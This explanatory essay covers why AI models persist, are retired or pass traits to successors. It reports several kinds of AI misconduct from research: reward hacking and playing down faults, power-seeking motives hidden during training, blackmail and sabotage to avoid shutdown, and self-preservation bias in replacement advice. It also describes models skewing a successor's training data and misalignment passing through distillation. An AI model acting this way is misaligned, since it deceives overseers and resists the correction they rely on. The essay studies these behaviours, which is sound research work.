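Customers now get more warning than they used to. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice before the planned shutdown of its Codex programming models. Its current policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster schedule. It does not always follow this policy. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining versions of GPT-4o would leave the API three months later, on 14 January 2027, and its list of shutdowns includes no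 explanation. Anthropic guarantees 60 days' notice.

### GPT-4o and the effect of attachment

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and became known for its warm, conversational manner. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after complaints from paying subscribers. Some needed more time to move their work to another model, and others preferred GPT-4o's style. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew it again, though business and education customers could still use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

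OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its API in stages. In November 2025 it announced that it would remove the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, giving developers about three months to switch, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. The oldest version was due to end on 23 October 2026. At the start of December, other companies' software could still use two versions, although nobody could select GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

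The complaints therefore kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the Keep4o campaign, which was still active in October. One supporter, known as BlueBeba, had just proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models under a suitable licence. BlueBeba asks only for the trained model, not the training data, methods or internal tools, and compares this to keeping a cooked dish without demanding the recipe. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to run but still too valuable to give away.

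Users' attachment to GPT-4o may have affected its successors more than GPT-4o itself. OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If so, the company deliberately copied a trait after deciding to drop the model that made it popular. This account comes from OpenAI's post justifying the retirement, which includes no measurement of how similar the models are. The people still campaigning in October clearly did not regard the successors as substitutes.

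Anthropic, by contrast, kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it on 5 January 2026, both to paying subscribers in its chat application and to developers who apply. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that it started with this model because many users and researchers valued its character, which it describes as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. It has not committed to keeping other retired models available. Both models had devoted users, but the outcome depended on how each company weighed those users' wishes against the cost.

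### Other reasons why old models last

The work of switching can keep a model in use even if nobody likes it. A business that has built software around one model has written instructions that suit it, checked for its typical mistakes and adjusted other programs to the format of its answers. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and the new model and compare answers, speed and price before switching. Redoing the earlier work and running these comparisons takes time, and a business may reasonably put it off while the old model still works well enough. This favors whichever model the business adopted first, because a rival has to be better by enough to justify the effort of switching.

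A low price can also keep an old model in use. In 2023, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $1.50 for each million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sent it, while GPT-4 cost $30. Many customers had no reason to pay twenty times as much to sort emails or fill in forms. Anthropic's cheapest models, called Haiku, have similarly outlasted its mid-priced ones, called Sonnet. Haiku lasted about nine months longer in the Claude 3 generation and four months longer among the October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5. Of the Claude 4.5 pair, only Haiku remains in service. But Anthropic also released new Haiku models less often, so the old ones may have lasted only because they had no replacement.

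Filling a low-cost niche protects a model only until another model can fill it. Demand for fast, simple answers, for example, has outlasted several of the models that met it. When OpenAI announced the end of its older GPT-4 versions in 2025, it suggested GPT-5 as the general replacement and GPT-4.1 for tasks that need a fast answer and no reasoning. A year later it scheduled GPT-4.1 for shutdown too, and it now recommends GPT-6 Luna for the work of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the small versions of both.

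Open weights give the strongest protection, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. By contrast, the vale.rocks essay points out that outside researchers can no longer test the model behind the first ChatGPT. The early models that anyone can still run are mostly those whose developers published them, and these were often not the most widely used. This affects which traits people can study and copy in future.

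### Stored weights, working models and descendants

Storing a model's weights costs very little. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records any preferences they express about later models, without committing to act on them. Its reasons include users' attachment, research, the possible welfare of models, and safety, since some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Newer models object to retirement less than older ones, however, according to *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026).

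In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's promise to preserve its models' weights but noted that they could still be lost if the company failed. He suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case and hold them until it is safe to publish them.

A stored model answers no queries and has no influence on new models, but it can be run again or used to train another model later. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available at some point, though it has set no date for most of them.

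A model can also stay in service after it stops producing new descendants, such as versions retrained by customers. In October 2024 OpenAI stopped letting customers retrain two small models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Businesses could keep using both models, and any retrained versions they had already made, until a shutdown date in September 2026. OpenAI is now extending this restriction, and from 6 January 2027 the customers who can still retrain models will no longer be able to start retraining jobs themselves, although they can keep running the models they have already retrained.

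OpenAI shuts down each of these retrained versions on the same date as the model it came from, however useful some of them are. Models retrained from published weights don't depend on the original developer in this way. Donut's many descendants on Hugging Face would keep working even if Naver, which made Donut, deleted its own copy.

### Whether persistence alone counts as selection

If neither of two models leaves descendants but one stays in service twice as long, it is unclear whether selection has favoured the one that lasted. Lewontin's principles concern reproduction as well as survival. Price, who counted picking apples as selection, would have said it had. Philosophers of biology have debated the same question about organisms, ecosystems and the planet.

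In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), Frédéric Bouchard proposes that fitness is how well a lineage persists, and that reproduction is one way of persisting. The quaking aspen, for example, sends up new stems from a shared root system, so a grove with thousands of stems may be a single genetic individual. It can grow, spread and survive for a very long time with few or no offspring, so counting only offspring would miss most of its success.

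The biologist W. Ford Doolittle goes further in *Natural Selection Through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia* (2014), arguing that a kind of natural selection can occur among things that neither reproduce nor compete. If some of them have features that help them last, those features will become more common among the survivors. Survivors also have more time to acquire other such features, so these could accumulate in a single entity. Doolittle wanted to show that life on Earth as a whole might have become self-stabilising in this way, an idea known as Gaia. Richard Dawkins had objected in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that selection for a self-regulating planet would require a population of competing planets that reproduce.

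Survival can change which traits are common. Suppose developers release ten warm models and ten plain ones every year, warm models stay in service for two years and plain ones for one, and no model influences the next. There will soon be twenty warm models in service and ten plain ones, so the share of warm models will rise from a half to two thirds and stay there. If warm models instead left twice as many successors as plain ones, their share would rise from a half to two thirds in one generation, then to four fifths, then to eight ninths, and would keep approaching one.

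Peter Godfrey-Smith identifies a deeper difference in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Complex traits usually need several changes, each building on the last. When a useful change spreads by reproduction, many individuals carry it, and any of them might undergo the next change. If each carrier has a probability $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one of $n$ carriers does is

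$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a lone survivor has a 0.1% chance of gaining a new trait, while the chance that at least one of a thousand carriers gains it is 63%. Reproduction can therefore help to create new traits, whereas culling mostly sorts existing ones. Doolittle would reply that a lone survivor can make up for small numbers by having more time, which is plausible for a biosphere that has lasted billions of years.

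The idea that lasting longer gives something more chances to acquire new features is much less plausible for an AI model. A model in service has fixed weights, so it acquires no new features however long it lasts. Running it on a thousand servers doesn't help, because the copies are identical and lack even the occasional mutations found among the cloned stems of an aspen grove. If a thousand developers each retrain a published model, however, any of them might add something new.

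Doolittle's argument fits a service such as ChatGPT better than it fits any model. In later work, Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen compared processes such as the nitrogen cycle to a song that outlives its singers, because the process continues while different organisms carry it out. ChatGPT has likewise continued since 2022 while OpenAI replaced the models behind it, and the company has had time to add features that keep people using it. But only a handful of services are this large, so it would be hard to show that any of them lasted because of its features rather than because it was early, well funded or lucky.

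It seems reasonable to treat differences in how long individual models stay in service as selection in Price's broad sense, as long as nobody expects them to produce new traits. These differences determine which behaviour users encounter and for how long. Claude Opus 3 will keep producing its philosophical monologues for subscribers as long as Anthropic keeps it running, but it will affect later models only if somebody trains them from its weights or on its writing, or deliberately imitates its character.

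## How retraining selects behaviour, and behaviour that affects its own survival

In the Price equation, retraining counts as transmission, but it often works by selection on a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that makes answers with a high rating, or reward, more likely, and it strengthens the habits behind those answers. The competition is then among habits within a single model, and a habit is fit if it influences the model's behaviour more after training than before.

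### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have used this idea to predict which motives training will produce. Their theory, the behavioural selection model, begins with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that affect what it does. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish in the middle of its camera's view. The pattern's influence is how much the robot's choices would change without the pattern.

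The pattern makes the robot more likely to reach, reaching leads to a higher reward, and the training algorithm strengthens the computations that made the robot reach. Patterns that lead to poorly rewarded actions lose influence in the same way. To predict how much influence a pattern will have once the AI is in use, Mallen and Shlegeris ask what actions it would lead to and how those actions would affect that influence.

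In this theory, a motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result. Describing an AI this way helps predict its behaviour and does not imply that it has feelings. Different motives can be equally fit. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on a task with ten automatic tests, and the reward is the number of tests passed. One test contains a mistake, so a program that does what the developer wanted passes nine, while a program with a special exception for the faulty test passes all ten.

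| Motive | Tests passed in training | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| To get a high reward | 10 | Exploits flaws in how people score its work |
| To gain power in the long run | 10 | Cooperates until it has a better route to power |
| To pass whatever tests it meets | 10 | Much the same as in training, but hard to predict in unfamiliar situations |
| To write what the developer wanted | 9 | Writes what the developer wanted |

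An AI that wants long-term power passes the faulty test because training might otherwise remove its motive before release. The first three motives all lead to the same reward, which is higher than the reward for the fourth.

Several other factors affect which of them emerges. Training may favour a simple motive that applies to every task, because every task reinforces it. Almost any long-term goal would lead an AI to seek a high reward, so there are many such goals that training could arrive at. But reasoning from a distant goal to the present task takes extra steps, which training may gradually remove if they never change what the AI does. The AI's pretraining text also matters. These factors favour different motives, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

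Mallen later clarified this by comparing AI motives to human ones. Some people want status, some are curious and some want children. Natural selection favoured all these motives in at least some of our ancestors, but they lead to very different lives today. Similarly, two AIs that behave identically in training may behave differently once they have new opportunities.

In the clarification, Mallen also accepts the main objection to the theory, that it omits reflection. An AI that can think about its own motives might revise them for reasons unrelated to reward, and Mallen thinks this could be the main source of an advanced AI's motives. Another limitation is that selection can act only on behaviour that occurs. If training penalises an AI early on for an obvious form of cheating, the AI may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. The theory is therefore probably most useful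 for the near future, and better at identifying motives that training would fail to remove than at predicting which one will appear.

### Fitness-seeking and how it might change in use

Fitness-seeking means being motivated to behave in whatever way gets one's behaviour reinforced or retained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several forms of it, which differ in what the AI is trying to obtain. One AI might want a high reward for the whole task, while another might want only its current action to be reinforced. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action at step $t$ in proportion to its return,

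$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an action that earns 1 immediately has a higher return than one that earns 1.1 at the next step, which is worth only 0.99. An AI that cares about the whole task would choose the 1.1. If the developer gives a single reward at the end and does not reduce its weight, the two AIs behave identically.

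An AI might also want to stay in use, even at the expense of reward. Developers can test whether an AI wants reward by truthfully offering it control of its own reward on an isolated computer, which Redwood Research calls an honest test. An AI that wants only reward should accept, even if the developers will then retrain or reject it, while one that wants to stay in use should decline. Developers who keep removing the AIs that accept could end up with ones that are harder to detect and more concerned with their own survival. This argument assumes idealised motives, and Redwood Research expects real AIs' motives to be less clear-cut.

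Current AIs already show some behaviour of this kind. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, they write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and they play down faults in their work. The essay describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, so it may come from many separate habits rather than a general wish for reward.

Fitness-seeking might also be unstable. An AI that learned to pursue reward in training may encounter a situation where nobody is giving rewards and have to work out what to pursue instead. Or a very ambitious task might lead one running copy to adopt an ambitious goal of its own. Redwood Research suggests that this copy could pass the goal on through shared memory, messages, or data for further training. A long-term goal gives an AI a reason to recruit other copies, whereas a wish for reward on the current task does not,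 so long-term goals might spread and displace short-term ones even if they rarely arise.

This possibility complicates the idea that a deployed model acquires no new features. Its weights stay fixed, but if its copies can write to a memory that other copies read, their behaviour can change without retraining. Redwood Research gives the example of a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. That case shows that a persona can spread through text, but it doesn't show that copies can develop a goal that leads them to recruit one another.

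### What retraining changes and what it leaves in place

If several motives produce the same behaviour in training, correcting the behaviour may leave the motive intact. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such corrections extend, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, sometimes to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

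Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling that data lowered it to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas did equally well. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

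The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model seems to have learned much more from the reasons than from the actions, although Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why.

They think Claude originally misbehaved because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when it had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. Anthropic describes pretraining as learning to imitate many characters, and the later stages as selecting one of them, the Assistant. Consistent with this account, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name.

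Pretraining may therefore work like the recurrent mutation in Frank's example, because every model that learns from such stories could acquire the same fault again. Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what the model had absorbed by adding documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The largest version cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. But that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether the benefits would survive retraining for another purpose.

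Training that removes a behaviour in tests may not remove it elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

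Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with narrower problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are compatible with Lindsey's assessment. Each of the ten faults already had public tests, so the agents knew what to correct, whereas a developer trying to change a model's whole character cannot test every situation.

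Retraining can also instil a preference for continued operation. For *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on single question-and-answer exchanges in which the AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. One answer explains that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Models trained on rewritten answers produced the strongest results. In one conversation that scored eight out of ten for self-preservation, the model clearly argued for its own survival but did not refuse an instruction or deceive anyone.

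### A test with two roles

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is uninformative if its developer has trained it to answer no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, instead looked for inconsistent advice. Their Two-role Benchmark for Self-Preservation consists of 1,000 invented scenarios in which a company is considering replacing one AI system with another. In every scenario, the new system has a higher average score, by up to five percentage points. Each model gives advice on every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor.

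The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model advises keeping the old system when playing that system, but advises replacing it when playing the successor. A model that consistently favours caution, or always favours the better system, scores zero. Of 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%, and eight of those were above 50%.

| Model | Keeps old system in both roles | Replaces it in both roles | Always favours itself | Always favours the other system |
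|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.2% | 19.1% | 75.9% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

A model that answered at random would score 25% in every column. Qwen almost never favoured the other system, so even its moderate rate is a real bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the opposite bias. In another test, where models used their own names and published scores, it agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. Its low self-preservation rate may partly reflect a habit of deferring to whatever the user proposes.

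Models tended to favour themselves most when the two systems were closely matched. In one scenario, a model playing the current system noted that its replacement was better on all four measures, then decided to "mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs", none of which appeared in the scenario. Models playing the successor typically dismissed such concerns. Several models still showed the bias when the old system produced more insecure code and was otherwise no better than the new one.

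More reasoning before answering reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. The wording of the scenario also affected the rate. For a Qwen model without extended reasoning, the normal rate was 76.6%. It fell to 67.9% when the successor was described as a retrained version of the old system, to 48.3% when the instructions put the company's interests first, and to 32.1% when they told the model to accept replacement. Telling it to be honest, helpful and harmless made no real difference. In most of these conditions, the rate fell proportionally more for the reasoning version of the same model, but that version's normal rate varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points) that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

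Some models recognised that they were being tested, which could have made them more careful. Migliarini and colleagues could suppress this recognition in two models, and they found no sign that it had lowered those models' rates.

### Self-preservation or role-playing

The models in this benchmark may simply have treated each role as an invitation to argue for the system they were playing. They were not facing replacement themselves, and some of the instructions include the sentence "You must speak as the system described." A lawyer who argues for one client and later for the opposing client is also inconsistent, but this is not evidence that the lawyer fears for either of them.

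Migliarini and colleagues compared the model's advice as the old system and as the successor with its advice as a neutral outsider. The successor's advice usually matched the neutral advice, while the old system's often did not, so they attribute the inconsistency mainly to resistance to replacement. This comparison does not rule out role-playing, because the successor was always the better system on average, and a model arguing for it would often agree with a neutral judge anyway.

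In the tests that used real model names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though the Claude model also had better scores. An AI trying to keep itself running should object to both replacements. Gemini's answers fit better with an AI that sees a successor from its own product line as a continuation of itself, or with one playing a loyal representative of Google.

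If a company asks its current AI system whether to replace it, a biased answer could influence the decision even if the bias came from role-playing. But if every model defended whichever system it was playing, replacement would slow for all of them, and the behaviour would give no lineage a selective advantage.

Some models also act to keep other models running. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models shutdown decisions. With no other AI in the scenario, GPT-4o tried to preserve itself in 1% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 2%. Adding another AI raised those rates to 43% and 83%. Yang also found that models sometimes protected the other AI, as earlier studies had reported. Such large changes from one added detail suggest the behaviour depends heavily on the situation, as role-playing would. A model that protects any AI it encounters gives its own lineage no special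 advantage.

### Whether such a bias could spread

A tendency towards self-preservation would spread by selection only if descendants inherited it and it changed real decisions about which models to keep or build on. The benchmark provides a rough check on inheritance, because many of the 23 models come from the same product families. Self-preservation rates differ by an average of 19 percentage points between two models from the same family and 24 between two from different families, so there is only a slight family resemblance. The rate rose from 20.3% in GPT-5.1 to 61.3% in its successor, GPT-5.2, a bigger gap than between most unrelated models. Retraining can evidently change this trait a great deal within one lineage.

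Models might also try to pass on the trait themselves. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on different ideas of what an AI means by "I". Each version learned from 1,200 questions and answers that identified the AI with its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The answers described what the AI was and when it would stop existing, but expressed no wish to survive. Hao and Ho then asked the models to choose among options in hypothetical situations.

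| What the AI learned to identify with | Rise in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Approved a needless copy of itself | Made its successor a continuation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | – | 15% | 4% |
| Its weights | 45 | 53% | 11% |
| Its running process | 52 | 24% | 10% |
| Its model family | 27 | 42% | 48% |
| Its goal | 8 | 43% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 24 | 45% | 43% |

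What the models protected depended on what they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their family objected more to ending the lineage, but became much more willing to lose their own weights or running process. A model that protects its lineage may therefore make its own replacement easier. Models that identified with their weights objected to deleting every copy, but in 74% of their answers they approved shutting down one deployment when an identical one would take over its work.

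In another scenario, the models prepared training data for a successor. The data contained equal numbers of examples of six ideas of the self, and the models could increase the share of one idea to half. Depending on the version, they did this for their own idea in 67% to 88% of answers. The original models also changed the mixture in two thirds of their answers, so the training mainly affected which idea they promoted. Nobody trained a successor on the chosen data, so the experiment shows that the models preferred to pass on their idea, but not that a successor would inherit it. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

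As for real decisions, developers still make most of them, and the benchmark measured only advice. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer reviews a model at regular intervals and follows the model's own advice in a share $a$ of reviews. The model advises keeping itself with probability $s$, and without its advice the developer would keep it with probability $d$. Its chance of surviving a review and the average number of reviews until its replacement are

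$$q = as + (1-a)d, \qquad \frac{1}{1-q}$$

In the benchmark, gpt-oss-20b advised keeping the old system in 57.7% of scenarios when it played that system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10%. If developers always followed this advice, gpt-oss-20b would last 2.4 reviews on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would last 1.1. If they followed it in one review out of twenty, and otherwise kept either model 10% of the time, gpt-oss-20b would last less than 3% longer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lasting longer would also do little to spread the trait unless it led to more descendants.

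Advice to customers could matter sooner, because people already ask AI models which products to buy. A model that favours its own product line might bring its developer more revenue, some of which would pay to train successors. Gemini's preference for its successor and GPT-5.1's similar preference for GPT-5.2 do not show that this has happened. Migliarini and colleagues could not determine whether such preferences came from deliberate tuning or from what the models had learned about product families. If developers tune every new model to recommend the company's products, the preference would recur in each generation even if no model inherited it from its predecessor.

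## How behaviour passes from one model to another by distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from what a teacher model produces. It can pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on, sometimes from data that seem unrelated to those habits. A company that tunes each new model separately can also re-create a preference in every generation without any model inheriting it.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

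At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next fragment a probability. In one form of distillation, the student has access to all of the teacher's probabilities and adjusts its weights to match them. If the teacher gives option $i$ the probability $t_i$ and the student gives it $s_i$, a common measure of the mismatch, called the loss, is

$$L=\sum_i t_i \ln\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every possible next word. Suppose the text so far is "The animal barking at the postman was a", and only three next words are possible.

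| | dog | fox | teapot | Loss on the right answer alone | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.004 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.105 | 0.115 |

If training used only the right answer, the two students would score equally well. But the distillation loss is about thirty times higher for B, because B rates a teapot as more likely than a fox. A student trained by distillation learns which wrong answers are nearly right, and so which things the teacher treats as similar.

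A developer that has only the teacher's text trains the student to predict that text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, write the average loss in this case as

$$\mathrm{E}[-\ln s(y)] = H(t) + L$$

where $y$ is text that the teacher produced and $H(t)$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. The student cannot change the entropy, so all it can do is reduce $L$. With unlimited text, both methods would therefore lead to the same student. With limited text, the student learns much less about unlikely options. If the training data contained ten of the teacher's completions of the sentence about the postman, there would be a 39% chance that none of them mentioned a fox.

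*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows how much more information the full probabilities contain. In its experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities at every position. A few hundred passages, each used many times, passed on about 90% as much of a teacher's preference as 20,000 passages did.

A student can still learn a lot from text, because the text shows how the teacher reaches its answers. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only the solutions with correct answers. The model's accuracy rose from 30% to 61%. The teacher was the same model, so it had no extra knowledge to pass on, and the improvement probably came from selecting correct solutions and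 from practice in writing them out. Students also copy features of a solution that are unrelated to the mathematics, such as the language it is written in.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In April 2026 Alex Cloud and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which a student model acquired a teacher model's trait from data that appeared unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they instructed the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, then had it produce only numbers. A student trained on these numbers named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite.

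The researchers gave the teacher its trait either by retraining it or through a standing instruction, such as a statement that it loves owls. In the number task, the teacher continued short sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any answer that contained anything else. They also found the effect when the data were computer code or written-out reasoning. In another test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved harmfully. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its output, yet the student still produced harmful answers.

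Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment in September. The service for retraining GPT-4.1 was no longer available, so they used three models with public weights instead. The effect was strong in Alibaba's Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

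Van der Weijden and colleagues also tried new traits and tasks. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, against 0.06% for the control. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, and for some animals, students became less likely to favour the animal their teacher favoured. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers. Single digits carried more of the signal than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected them to carry less because they leave less room for it.

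Reading the numbers would not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish between control sequences and those from a teacher model that preferred pandas, and it did barely better than chance.

The measured size of the effect also depends on the question researchers ask. Many Qwen students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal when asked for a story. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using both kinds of question.

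### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, and they proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training or some other change shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the student's training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

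$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless the teacher's change had no effect on those outputs. This holds whatever the prompts are about, so a student trained on number sequences from an owl-loving copy of itself also takes a small step towards loving owls. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights has different effects in each.

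*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step of training. Real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens in later steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

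The student never trained on digits, but it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing. At a typical training step, the direction that improved its match to the extra outputs was almost unrelated to the direction that improved digit recognition. The overlap averaged less than 1% of the maximum, but it was positive at 78% of steps. This small bias accumulated over many steps and produced the whole effect. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from every step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its digit recognition fell to chance.

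### What the student learns

"We don't know exactly how it works", Cloud told IBM in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) have since argued, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that the student mostly learns a single change to its internal activity. As a model processes text, an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the numbers inside it in a fairly constant direction. Researchers call this shift a steering vector and can add or remove it artificially.

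When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had its instruction. When they added the vector and left out the instruction, the student acquired the preference. Training also gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the effect. The theory also explains why some traits fail to pass on. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make Qwen prefer those animals, and students did not learn to prefer them either.

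A steering vector for a preference, such as liking cats, changes both what a model writes about and small details of its output that are peculiar to that model. Filtering removes references to cats but leaves those details. A copy of the same model can reproduce them by learning the vector, and so acquires the preference too. A different model represents cats differently, so learning the same details does not give it the preference. A student may also acquire traits that its teacher never had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits similar to the teacher's also become more likely, in recognisable clusters.

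In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues describe how this change builds up during training. They score each piece of the teacher's text by how much more likely it is under the biased instruction than under neutral ones:

$$G=\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{biased})-\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{neutral})$$

The average score over the biased teacher's own text cannot be negative, although individual sequences can have negative scores. Training on this text therefore pushes a student with the same weights towards the trait on average, and the student drifts that way as long as the pushes outweigh random variation.

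A sequence's score correlated only weakly with the effect of training on it once (0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 training steps, the average score correlated strongly with drift (0.77 to 0.85). Some of this increase comes from averaging, because each point in the second comparison is a whole training run on sequences with similar scores. Stronger evidence is that preventing the drift prevents most of the transfer.

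Liu and colleagues also tested every pairing of three models as teacher and student. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences. Before training, the student scored how owl-like each sequence was, and it then trained on the 10,000 with the highest scores. The table gives the share of answers in which the student named owls.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
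| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

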